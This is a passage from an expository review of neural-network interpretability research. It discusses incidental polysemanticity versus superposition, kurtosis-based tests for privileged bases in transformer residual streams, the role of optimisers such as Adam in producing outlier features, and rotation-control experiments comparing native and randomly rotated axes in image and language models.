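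A commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on the training data never containing two features in the same input. If a dog and an aeroplane did appear together, the shared neuron's value would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the network would miss both. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features occurred independently, perhaps to zero with enough training. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but called it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They had not tested how the result changes with how often features occur together.

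Shi and colleagues analyse the same two-feature code without restricting which features occur together. If each feature has probability p, the ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the feature's variance, or about 99 percent at p = 0.01. Sharing a neuron therefore adds little error when features are rare, which supports the researchers' reply. But some error remains, and long training could still separate the features if the network has spare neurons.

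Co-occurrence can also cause mixing. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this for sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild another network's activations from a few active units. When activity is limited, features that often occur together can end up sharing a unit. The effect of co-occurrence therefore depends on the kind of network and what it is trained to do.

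The commenter also asked why the model needs a sparsity penalty, since opposite-sign sharing would not increase the loss without one. The researchers replied that without the penalty the hidden layer would be rotationally symmetric, so it would not be meaningful to ask whether a single neuron represents several features. That repeats the strong version of the symmetry argument, which does not follow from the mathematics. The narrower claim that nothing else in this model would concentrate a feature on one neuron is enough to justify the penalty.

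The hidden layer has no activation function, which is a more serious limitation for the question of sufficiency. A ReLU there would turn the aeroplane's −1 into 0 and lose the information, so ReLU neurons cannot share features in this way. The researchers suggest that later layers could instead use context to distinguish two features on the same neuron. They leave open whether an activation function would concentrate features as the penalty does. The published paper also identifies noise in the neurons as a cause of polysemanticity. The case against the sufficiency of an architecturally privileged basis rests more on the experiments by Elhage and colleagues.

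### Why polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

Units can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the earlier example of French and computer code. Some computations also need neurons that respond to more than one quantity. A layer can multiply x and y by approximating (x + y)² and (x − y)² with separate groups of neurons, because the squares differ by 4xy. Those neurons respond to both x and y, even though the layer has only two quantities to represent.

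*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may appear polysemantic only because the inputs that activate it share a word form. For example, a neuron active for both river banks and savings banks may just be detecting the word "bank".

Whether incidental polysemanticity counts as superposition depends on the definition. It meets Shi and colleagues' definition, because the dog and aeroplane features lie on the same line in activation space and a ReLU readout recovers both. But the layer has no more features than dimensions, so it does not meet the looser definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Under either definition, the shared neuron is not evidence that the layer had too few dimensions for its features.

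If neurons are polysemantic because the layer is too narrow, widening it to one neuron per feature could solve the problem. If they are polysemantic by accident, the number of neurons may have to approach the square of the number of features, and changing the training might work better. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. A sparsity penalty can have opposite effects in the two cases. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, it removes superposition but raises the error, because the network stops representing the less important features. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, it helps produce the shared neurons.

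Toy models cannot show how common either cause is in large networks. Their designers decide how many features to include, how often each occurs and which occur together, and these choices largely determine the result. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a large language model, so the collision formula, for instance, cannot predict how many of the model's neurons are shared by accident.

Elhage and colleagues argue that many features in language must be extremely rare. For example, a modestly well-known person is presumably mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens. Such rarity makes superposition more plausible, but it does not rule out features sharing neurons by accident, because features that rare seldom occur together.

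Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. To show that a layer holds more features than dimensions, researchers would have to recover that many features from it, and a list of polysemantic neurons is not enough. Shi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kong and colleagues, who split neurons into sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On small logic tasks, this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, most of all where many features shared each neuron. Kong and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer collisions between features, but splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the weights of a finished network are enough to tell the two causes apart, or whether researchers would need a record of its training.

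## Experiments that rotate and retrain whole networks

Researchers don't know the features of a full-size network, but they can still rotate its axes and see whether anything changes. In 2023, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah published experiments of this kind on the residual stream of a language model, where the architecture does not favor any particular axes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal published theirs the same year, using an image network whose layers have activation functions.

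### Outliers in the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each and called a value an outlier if its size exceeded 6. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the coordinates produced at least one outlier.

This would be very unlikely on arbitrary axes. A feature would contribute only about 1/36 of its length to a typical coordinate, so it would need a length of about 215 to reach 6 there, and most other coordinates would then have large values too.

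A count of outliers depends on the threshold, so Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, which compares the largest entries of a vector with the rest. For an activation vector h with d coordinates, the uncentred version is

κ = (mean of hⱼ⁴) / (mean of hⱼ²)².

Some papers subtract the mean of the coordinates first, which usually makes little difference here. Kurtosis is lowest, at 1, when all the entries have the same size. It is highest, at d, when only one entry is nonzero. Take a vector with a single entry of 5 and 1,279 zeros. The mean fourth power is 625/1,280 and the mean square is 25/1,280, so

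κ = (625/1,280) / (25/1,280)² = 1,280.

A random rotation keeps the vector's length at 5 but spreads it over all the coordinates, which now have a typical size of about 0.14. They look like independent draws from a Gaussian centred on zero. The mean fourth power of such a Gaussian is three times the square of its mean square, so κ falls to about 3.

The same holds for a vector that combines many features. If each feature lies along a random direction, the values it adds to the coordinates look Gaussian, and their sum does too. The expected kurtosis is therefore about 3 however many features are active. The kurtosis of even one random direction in 1,280 dimensions typically differs from 3 by only about 0.14, so an average far above 3 is strong evidence of a privileged basis.

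A kurtosis of 3 does not rule out a privileged basis. If each of 1,280 features has its own axis and k of them are active at equal strength, the kurtosis is 1,280/k. With 10 active features it is 128, but with 427 it is about 3, the same as for random axes, even though every feature still lines up with a unit. Elhage and colleagues mention another such case, in which the strengths of the features follow a Gaussian distribution. They consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, but the test cannot confirm this.

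The kurtosis of the trained model's activations was far above 3, but applying a random rotation to the same activations brought it to almost exactly 3. This rotation control shows that the residual stream has an empirically privileged basis.

High kurtosis does not show that the privileged coordinates mean anything, because it depends only on the sizes of the entries. A coordinate with the value 50 for every token would produce a high kurtosis but carry no information about the text. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *From Attention to Activation* that the same coordinates have outliers whatever the input, and suspect that these coordinates correspond to no meaningful feature. But Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with the outlier coordinates. Settling whether the coordinates are meaningful requires measuring what they respond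 to.

### Normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues then looked for something in the model that treats coordinates differently. The standard normalisation step, LayerNorm, does so in two ways: it subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and it multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. They trained a model with a replacement,

α h / RMS(h),

where RMS(h) is the root mean square of the coordinates and α is a single learned number. This operation is the same on any rotated axes. The new model predicted text as well as the original, and its kurtosis was, if anything, higher. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, later compared several kinds of normalisation and found outliers with all of them, including one with no learned parameters.

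Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store activations with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small number's digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that training might avoid this loss by putting features of different sizes on different coordinates.

The new normalisation step let Elhage and colleagues test this on the trained model by rotating its residual stream and adjusting the weights to match. The model's test loss was about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error). On average, random rotations raised the loss by much less than it varied between models trained from different random starts.

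*S2D* (2026) cites this line of work as confirmation that the outliers are "not functionally necessary". Rotating trained weights supports a narrower conclusion, that the model does not need its large activation components to line up with individual axes. The rotation preserves the length of each activation vector, so a large component that lay along one axis is still there, now along a mixture of axes, and the model may still need it.

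### Training with rotations built in

Rounding could still affect the gradients during training. To test for this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers:

- **Shared rotation.** Every layer reads from the stream through the same rotation R and writes back through its inverse. The layers all work on one set of axes, while the stream stores its values on another.
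- **Independent rotations.** Every read and every write has its own random rotation, so no set of axes is common to the layers.

Both models performed essentially as well as the baseline. Their losses differed slightly early in training, but within about a billion tokens the differences were no larger than noise. The kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both models.

In the model with a shared rotation, the outliers had moved to the vectors that entered the MLPs after the rotation, which had tails about as heavy as in the baseline. With exact arithmetic this would have to happen, because the model is the baseline with its stream written in other coordinates, and the training algorithm makes the same updates to its weights. Only rounding in the stream could have made a difference, so the result is good evidence against rounding as the cause of the outliers, but little evidence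 about other causes.

In the model with independent rotations, the vectors entering the MLPs had only slightly heavy tails, mainly in the early layers. Elhage and colleagues infer that a single layer has a small effect and that large outliers emerge when all the layers use the same axes. Since this model also trained normally, a transformer does not need a common privileged basis to perform well, even though ordinary training gives it one.

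The choice of axes can still affect how fast a transformer learns. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) report that rotating all the parameters together before applying the Adam training algorithm slowed the training of GPT-2, a language model, by 16 percent. Such a rotation mixes weights from across the network, whereas the rotations that Elhage and colleagues built in affect only the connection between each layer and the residual stream. Adam appears to benefit from some axes in which the weights are stored, but not from a residual-stream basis that all the layers share.

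### Replacing Adam

Elhage and colleagues largely ruled out normalisation and rounding, and suspected the Adam optimiser, whose updates depend on the axes, as the source of the privileged basis. They did not train a model without Adam, and said another mechanism might be involved.

Caples and Neuhaus trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which treats all directions alike. They measured excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so arbitrary axes should give 0. It rose above 100 during training with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD. They chose such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss.

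The comparison shows that replacing Adam with SGD can remove the outliers. But besides treating axes differently, SGD does not adapt its step size to past gradients, and the SGD run was far longer. Two later experiments separate these factors.

Singh trained two transformers whose starting weights differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, which left their outputs identical. Under ordinary Adam, which scales the step for each coordinate separately, the two separated at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 percent. They stayed indistinguishable under plain gradient descent and under a modified Adam that keeps the adaptive step size but uses one size for all coordinates. The dependence on axes therefore comes from scaling coordinates individually, although the experiment concerns attention heads and does not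 measure outliers.

Kaul and colleagues kept Adam's per-coordinate scaling but rotated its axes. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step from the result and rotates that step back. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, kurtosis was 140 with ordinary Adam and 3.0 with OrthoAdam. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was almost the same, at 26.6 and 26.8. The two optimisers differ only in their axes, so this is the most direct evidence that Adam's axes cause the outliers.

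He and colleagues obtained a similar result with SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam on rotated axes and updates the rotation during training. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with Muon in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Muon's updates do not depend on the choice of axes. Both groups wanted to reduce outliers because outliers make it harder to run a model at low numerical precision.

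| Experiment | Parameters | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with the alternative | Expected on arbitrary axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caples and Neuhaus | 12 million | over 100 | about 0 (SGD with momentum) | 0 |
| He and colleagues | 125 million | 61 | 5.1 (SOAP) | 1 to 3 |
| Kaul and colleagues | 130 million | 140 | 3.0 (OrthoAdam) | 3 |
| Park and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1,819 | 361 (Muon) | 0 |

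The values in the last column differ because the groups define kurtosis differently. He and colleagues average each coordinate over many inputs before comparing coordinates, which lowers the value for arbitrary axes. The values therefore can't be compared across rows, but each row shows a large fall in kurtosis within one experiment.

Changing the optimiser is not always enough, since the value was still 361 with Muon. Park and colleagues reduced it to 0.04 only when they also replaced the separate gain for each coordinate with a single gain and added a learned matrix next to the embeddings. With all three changes, a model trained on a trillion tokens stayed free of outliers.

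Kaul and colleagues also tested the effect of gains. Their OrthoAdam model had a single gain, and when they gave each coordinate its own, the kurtosis rose from 3 to 381. A researcher can fold these gains into the next matrix after training, but during training each one is a separate parameter tied to one axis.

The OrthoAdam model also had a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Ordinary softmax makes the weights sum to 1, while the modified version lets a head give little weight to every token. Restoring ordinary softmax raised the kurtosis to 323. This result is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention scores and does not single out any coordinate of the residual stream. In longer training runs, the high kurtosis was mostly confined to the first token, where it was 446, compared with 20 for the other tokens.

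Caples and Neuhaus call Adam the "primary cause" of the outliers. The larger experiments support a causal role for Adam, but He and colleagues more cautiously attribute the outliers to its interaction with normalisation layers. When they removed those layers and made other changes to keep training stable, outliers shrank even with Adam.

Training can privilege axes even when the architecture does not, and this matters more for the argument from symmetry than exactly how much each cause contributes.

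### Rotating an image network

Brown and colleagues asked whether a layer with an activation function could work equally well on other axes. They started with a small convolutional network that SGD had trained to 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then altered it one layer at a time:

1. They multiplied the first layer's values by a random rotation, before the activation function.
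2. They froze that layer and retrained all the later ones on the same images.
3. They rotated and froze the second layer, retrained the layers after it, and continued in this way through the network.

Retraining did not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell significantly. If the layers had been linear, the next layer could have undone each rotation exactly. Freezing more layers increased the damage, although the first few layers were relatively resistant. Replacing the same layers with random, untrained weights did about as much damage. Rotating and freezing only one layer also reduced accuracy significantly, especially deeper in the network.

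Unlike random weights, the rotated layers still contained everything that training had put into their weighted sums, because a rotation discards no information. The loss must therefore come from applying the activation function on the wrong axes. The trained weights are useful only when that function acts on the axes they were trained with.

Brown and colleagues froze each layer immediately after rotating it, so its weights could not adapt. The network might have learned just as well if they had rotated the random initial weights and then trained every layer. The experiment therefore does not show that a network must use one particular set of axes from the start.

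They conclude that the directions represented by individual neurons are "in fact significant". That is right if it means that those directions matter to the computation. It does not follow that a person could interpret each neuron, because a rotation can also damage a layer whose neurons are all polysemantic. Take the earlier code for three features on two neurons, let the features vary in strength, and turn the activations by 45 degrees before the ReLU:

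- Feature 2 at full strength changes from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71).
- Feature 3 at half strength changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.71), which the ReLU leaves alone.

The two inputs had different activations before the rotation but identical ones after it, so retraining later layers could not separate them. The lost accuracy thus reflects a dependence on the axes, which both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can have.

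### Different training runs, different axes

Even if only certain axes work for a given set of weights, independently trained networks might arrive at the same ones. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers from different random starts, with the training images in different orders. Since the order of neurons is arbitrary, they matched each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other to maximize the total correlation between matched neurons.

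The average correlation stayed well below 1 and hardly changed even in networks 32 times as wide. At all but the narrowest widths, it was lower for two trained networks than for two untrained ones, so training had made the networks' neurons less alike. A network can depend on its axes even if other axes would have worked too.

This conflicts with one reading of earlier work on averaging networks, that wide networks learn the same neurons. In that work, reordering the neurons of one network to match another and then averaging the weights worked better the wider the networks were. Brown and colleagues conclude that this is mainly because wide networks tolerate disturbances better. They found that averaging also became less harmful with width when they did not reorder the neurons, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one.

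The low correlations also limit what Yamins and Nayebi's theorem implies in practice. The theorem requires layers to be exact linear functions of each other. Either the layers of these image networks don't meet that requirement, or the theorem's guarantee covers only some of the neurons.

Brown and colleagues copied the first blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from a new random start. Freezing two blocks was enough to significantly raise the correlation between the two networks' neurons in the later layers, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. The axes of the later layers seem to depend on those of the early layers, which in turn depend on the random start. A linear residual stream does not seem to carry the axes forward, since the correlations in a ResNet-20 were much the same with and without one.

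*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared the residual streams of nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small transformer language model, trained from different random starts. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than predicting their mean would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the autoencoder worked almost as well as it did on the copy it was trained on. The copies therefore seem to represent much the same information along different directions.

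McCann describes the fitted rotations as uniformly random, which would mean that the copies' native axes have nothing in common. Each rotation's measured distance from leaving the axes unchanged is within 0.1 percent of √(2 × 512) = 32, the distance predicted for a random rotation. But randomly reordering the 512 axes gives nearly the same distance, so this measure cannot distinguish axes that mix from axes that have only changed places. McCann also found that the rotations' eigenvalues, which describe the angles through which a rotation turns the space, follow the pattern expected of random rotations. A random reordering spreads its eigenvalues almost as evenly, so this test is not very sensitive to the difference either. The results therefore do not rule out the modest agreement between individual axes that de Varda and colleagues found across language models.

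## Native axes compared with random rotations in trained networks

Kurtosis cannot show whether a network's units mean anything, so researchers must compare each unit with something outside the network, such as a labelled concept or a unit of another network. They repeat the comparison on randomly rotated axes because some units will match by chance.

### How a rotation control works

The control uses recorded activations and leaves the network itself unchanged:

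1. Run the network on n inputs and record the d units of one layer. This gives a table X with n rows and d columns.
2. Score the columns one at a time, for instance by counting how many match a labelled concept.
3. Draw a random rotation Q, with every rotation equally likely, and compute XQ. Each column of XQ is a weighted mix of all the original units.
4. Score the columns of XQ in the same way, and repeat with other random rotations.

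The rotation discards no information, so any difference in score comes from the choice of axes.

The native basis is empirically privileged in a way that matters for interpretation if its axes score higher than randomly rotated ones. If the scores are equal, the native axes are no better for interpretation than arbitrary ones, even if some units look interpretable.

Native axes could also score lower than random ones. If every feature in a layer of 1,000 units puts a weight of the same size, about 0.03, on every unit, the best native axis has a cosine of about 0.03 with each feature, while the best of 1,000 random axes typically reaches about 0.1. In that case, training would have kept the features from aligning with the native axes.

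Comparisons with random rotations can falsely suggest a privileged basis when one unit varies far more than the rest. If one of 1,000 units has 100 times the standard deviation of each of the others, it dominates nearly every random mixture. The rotated columns then all resemble that unit and match little else, whether or not the native units mean anything. Scaling every unit to the same standard deviation before rotating prevents this.

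### Concept detectors in an image network

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of such units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) quotes this as the default assumption. If that assumption were right, a unit that responds to lamps would be unremarkable, because almost any direction would respond to something recognisable.

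Bau and colleagues tested the assumption on AlexNet, an image classifier, which in this case had learned to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. They studied its last convolutional layer, which has 256 units. Each unit produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position in the image. As a standard of comparison, they assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. They then scored each unit as follows:

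1. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the images.
2. Mark the region of each image where the unit exceeds it.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked and labelled regions share by the total area they cover together. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

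This threshold is lenient: two regions of 1,000 pixels each need to share only about 77 pixels to reach it. Chance would produce far less overlap for a rare concept, but a unit can meet the threshold even if it responds mostly to other things. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

A random rotation reduced that number by 80 percent, and partial rotations reduced it by less. In a longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on scenes and another trained on objects. Both networks lost many of their detectors. The scene network lost more, but it had more to begin with.

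Such a loss is plausible because a random axis in this layer gives each of the 256 units a weight of about 1/16. A lamp detector therefore contributes about a sixteenth of its value, mixed with contributions from all the other units, and the positions where the mixture is strongest may not contain lamps.

The rotation did not harm the network's ability to classify images. Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest from new random weights, reaching 51.9 percent accuracy with the native activations and 51.7 percent with the rotated ones. Brown and colleagues found large losses when they rotated layers, but they applied the rotation before the activation function. Zhou and colleagues applied it afterwards, where the next layer's weights can undo it. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if one has far more units that match concepts.

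The score that dropped by 80 percent counts different concepts, so it would also fall if many rotated axes matched the same one. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations directly, so a few highly variable units could account for part of the drop. The rotated axes still matched about a fifth as many concepts as the native ones, so a plausible label for one unit is weak evidence without a control.

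The experiment shows that the native axes match concepts better than random axes do, but some other rotation might match them even better. It therefore does not fully establish the alternative that Bau and colleagues proposed, that learning "converges to a special basis".

The disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues may come from different ways of judging directions. For most concepts, Zhou and colleagues found that the best single unit beat the best random mixture both in its IoU and in the images that activated it most. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random mixture looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower. Judging directions only by their top images could therefore miss a difference that appears across the whole dataset. A direction also gets a low score if it tracks something coherent that isn't on the list of concepts.

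AlexNet applies a ReLU to each of these units, so the result fits the view that a privileged basis helps. It does not show that one is sufficient, because human raters agreed on a description for only 194 of the 256 units. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training. Its accuracy was about the same, but it had significantly fewer detectors. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. Both versions apply the same activation function to individual units, so the number of interpretable units depends on more than the activation function.

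### Axes that recur in other networks

Researchers can also compare a network's units with those of another network instead of with a list of labels. Khosla and Williams (2023) developed a score for this comparison in *Soft Matching Distance*. They designed it to ignore the order of units, which is arbitrary, but to change when the axes rotate.

For networks of equal size, the score pairs units one to one to maximise their correlation, as Brown and colleagues did. For networks of different sizes, Khosla and Williams split the pairings:

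s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ρ(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where ρ(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the correlation between unit i of one network and unit j of the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight on that pair. If the networks have 3 and 6 units, each unit of the smaller network has a total weight of 1/3 to distribute, and each unit of the larger network receives 1/6.

A simpler score would pair each unit with its best match and let several units share a partner, but it can give two unrelated networks perfect scores against the same third network. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each, no unit of X correlates with any unit of Y, and network Z contains copies of all six. Matching X to Z or Y to Z then gives a perfect score under the simpler method and 0.5 under soft matching.

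Khosla and Williams gradually rotated the axes of image classifiers and compared them with other classifiers. The similarity score was highest on the native axes and fell steadily as the rotation increased. This held in both early and late layers, for two networks with different random starts, for two architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different sets of images.

This result is compatible with the low correlations that Brown and colleagues found between trained networks, because neurons in two networks can match better than random mixtures do and still differ a great deal. Khosla and Williams compared native axes with rotated ones, while Brown and colleagues compared matched neurons with a perfect correlation of 1 and with neurons in untrained networks.

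Khosla and Williams suggest that activation functions such as ReLU favour certain bases. Some of the agreement could also come from the distribution of responses that a ReLU gives each unit, with many zeros and occasional large values, because mixing units destroys that distribution. Comparing untrained networks in the same way would show how much agreement exists before learning.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests whether the shared axes are useful. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers with an added objective, which was either to match a layer of a reference network as closely as possible or to differ from it. The matching networks classified images more accurately at every layer tested, and the gap in accuracy was larger in deeper layers.

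Srivastava and colleagues conclude that privileged axes improve performance when a network has activation functions. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because soft matching depends on the information in a layer as well as on its axes. A network could lower its soft-matching score by discarding useful information that the reference network represents. A better test would push the axes apart while holding the distances between inputs fixed.

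The same question arises for brains. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that axes are consistent between individual people, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks for the same sense. They also report advantages of these axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. De Varda and colleagues say the later full study covers vision and hearing, and that its native axes come much closer to the best possible alignment than those they found in language models.

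An axis can recur across networks without matching a concept that people can name. Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units have no evident meaning, even though the axes of their networks agreed at above-chance levels. Conversely, if one network represented legal language with a single unit and another spread it over many, the unit in the first would have a clear meaning but no counterpart in the second.

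Superposition can reduce agreement between units even when two networks represent the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) analyze this effect in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. Suppose all features vary independently and with equal variance. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match in the other network mixes that feature equally with two others, their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If one network pairs features 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, matched units share one of their two features and have a correlation of 0.5.

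They then trained pairs of toy networks with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons, each with a ReLU. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random initialization. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features but combined them differently. Across the toy networks, almost all neurons had feature weights that correlated below 0.5 with those of their best match in the other network. When the researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate the features, agreement in the 32-neuron pair rose close to 1. An architecturally privileged basis therefore does not guarantee that networks learn the same units, and networks whose units differ may still represent the same features.

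### Residual-stream units in 12 language models

The convolutional networks in these experiments apply activation functions to individual units. De Varda and colleagues ran the control on the residual stream, which has no activation function. They tested 12 models from the GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Mamba is not a transformer, but its results were similar to those of the other families.

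For whole sentences, they averaged each unit's values over the tokens. They left out the first token, because in most models its activations were orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the results. They also rescaled each unit's values to the same spread, which helps keep a few highly variable units from dominating the rotated axes.

They compared these units with three kinds of target: units in other models, small volumes of brain tissue called voxels, and linguistic properties. The matching score works as follows:

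1. For each target, find the unit whose values correlate with it most strongly on one set of inputs, ignoring the sign.
2. Measure the correlation of that pair on inputs held back from the search.
3. Average the result over all targets.

The held-back inputs matter because the best of hundreds of units will look good by chance on the inputs used to select it. This score lets several targets share a unit, a weakness that soft matching avoids, and it favours models with more units. Rotation doesn't change the number of units, so the comparison between native and rotated axes is still fair.

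De Varda and colleagues also used partial rotations. A rotation turns a high-dimensional space by some angle in each of several separate planes, and a partial rotation turns it by the same fraction of every angle. If the native axes matter, the score should fall steadily as this fraction rises from 0 to 1. They averaged the score over ten random rotations at each fraction.

Finally, they used gradient descent, starting from the native axes, to search for the rotation with the highest matching score, and tested the result on held-out inputs. This gives an estimate of how well any rotated set of axes could do. The true maximum may be higher, since the search can stop at a local maximum.

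The native axes beat random rotations on average for every target:

| Target | Native score minus random score | Comparisons in which native axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses to 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
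| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of perceptual qualities | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

De Varda and colleagues compared a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with 11 other models and with a second copy trained from a different random initialization. The average correlation with the other models was 0.27 on native axes and 0.25 on random ones. The two copies agreed better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation about as much as it did for models from different families. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more alike overall without much increasing the advantage of native axes over random ones.

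The brain data came from voxels in the language networks of nine people, the regions that respond selectively to language, recorded as they read the same sentences in a scanner. The native scores were only 0.065 and 0.071, but brain scans are noisy. Even the more reliable voxels the team selected had average correlations of just 0.09 and 0.13 between two sessions in which a person read the same sentences. Random rotation lowered the scores by 17 and 27 percent. The larger effect became marginal when the team required matched pairs to correlate positively, a change they traced to an artefact in the largest GPT-2 model.

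**Linguistic properties.** The remaining targets test whether units match properties people can name. In some tasks, a unit had to distinguish a correct item from an incorrect one, such as "caterpillars, and other insects" from "caterpillars, and other gems". In others, its values had to follow people's ratings of 13,372 words, such as how strongly they associate a word with hearing or how pleasant they find it.

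The grammar result combines 12 types of construction. The native axes did better on average for every type, and significantly better for eight. The advantage appeared larger for contrasts that depend on the form of a word, such as irregular forms and agreement, than for purely structural ones.

The results also held across layers. With eight targets tested at four depths, the average gap was positive in all 32 cases and significant in 28.

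### Concentrated readouts and growth during training

De Varda and colleagues also tested whether information about a property was concentrated in a few units. They fitted a weighted sum of all the units to predict each property, then used the kurtosis of the weights to measure how concentrated they were. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on the native axes than on random ones.

The fitting method, ridge regression, penalises the sum of the squared weights. Rotation leaves that sum unchanged, so the penalty doesn't favour the native axes, and the concentration must come from the activations. But De Varda and colleagues fitted these weights themselves, so the result shows only that a readout could rely more heavily on a few units. The model's later layers may not do so. The researchers suggest that concentrated readouts reduce interference between features, but they did not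 test this.

The study tracked when the advantage arises by comparing pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training, for five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. The models in each pair had different random starts and saw the data in different orders. The average gap between native and random axes was 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 by the end. Most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens, and the gap was still growing at the last checkpoint.

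In the larger models, native and random scores both peaked early, fell and then partly recovered, while the gap between them slowly increased. The native axes therefore became more distinctive even while the two models' units matched less well.

De Varda and colleagues conclude that the architecture contributes little, if anything, to the advantage and that most of it comes from learning. The measurement before training supports only the narrower claim that the architecture creates little advantage by itself, because an architectural feature may take effect only as the weights change. For example, the gains in a normalisation step usually all start at the same value and diverge only during training. The Adam optimiser is another possible source of the advantage, and the privileged basis of the models' MLP neurons may also carry over to the residual stream.

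### A small gain over random, a large gap to the best

The native axes' advantage appears in all 12 comparisons, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it may be too small to help much in practice. In comparisons between language models, random axes achieve more than 90 percent of the native axes' score. Studying residual-stream coordinates one by one should therefore reveal, on average, only slightly more than studying random directions.

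The average does not show how the advantage is distributed across units. A gap of 0.021 could mean that every unit is slightly better than a random direction, or that a tenth of the units have an advantage of 0.21 and the rest have none. In the second case, that minority would be worth studying, and the next step would be to find it. The concentrated readouts are weak evidence of some unevenness, but they concern weights that predict particular properties, not how well each unit matches another model.

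The learned rotation scored higher than the native axes for all 12 models on every target. With all language-responsive voxels included, random axes scored 0.037, native axes 0.044 and the learned rotation 0.057 in one experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. In both, the native axes scored about a third of the way from the random axes to the learned rotation. The gap between the native axes and the learned rotation was larger for the other models and the linguistic properties.

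This gap is somewhat expected for a single linguistic property, because the search only has to turn one axis towards the direction that best predicts the property, and a direction that can draw on every unit will usually beat the best single unit. To check whether the result depended on fitting a separate rotation for each task, De Varda and colleagues fitted one rotation to all 16 tasks. It did almost as well, with average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78. But those tasks contain only 23 properties or ratings, and the models have hundreds of axes, so a rotation can align 23 axes with them and leave the rest without any clear meaning.

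The comparison between models is a stricter test, because a single rotation has to improve the match with all the units of another model. The large gap in this comparison is therefore better evidence that much of what the models share lies along directions that combine several units.

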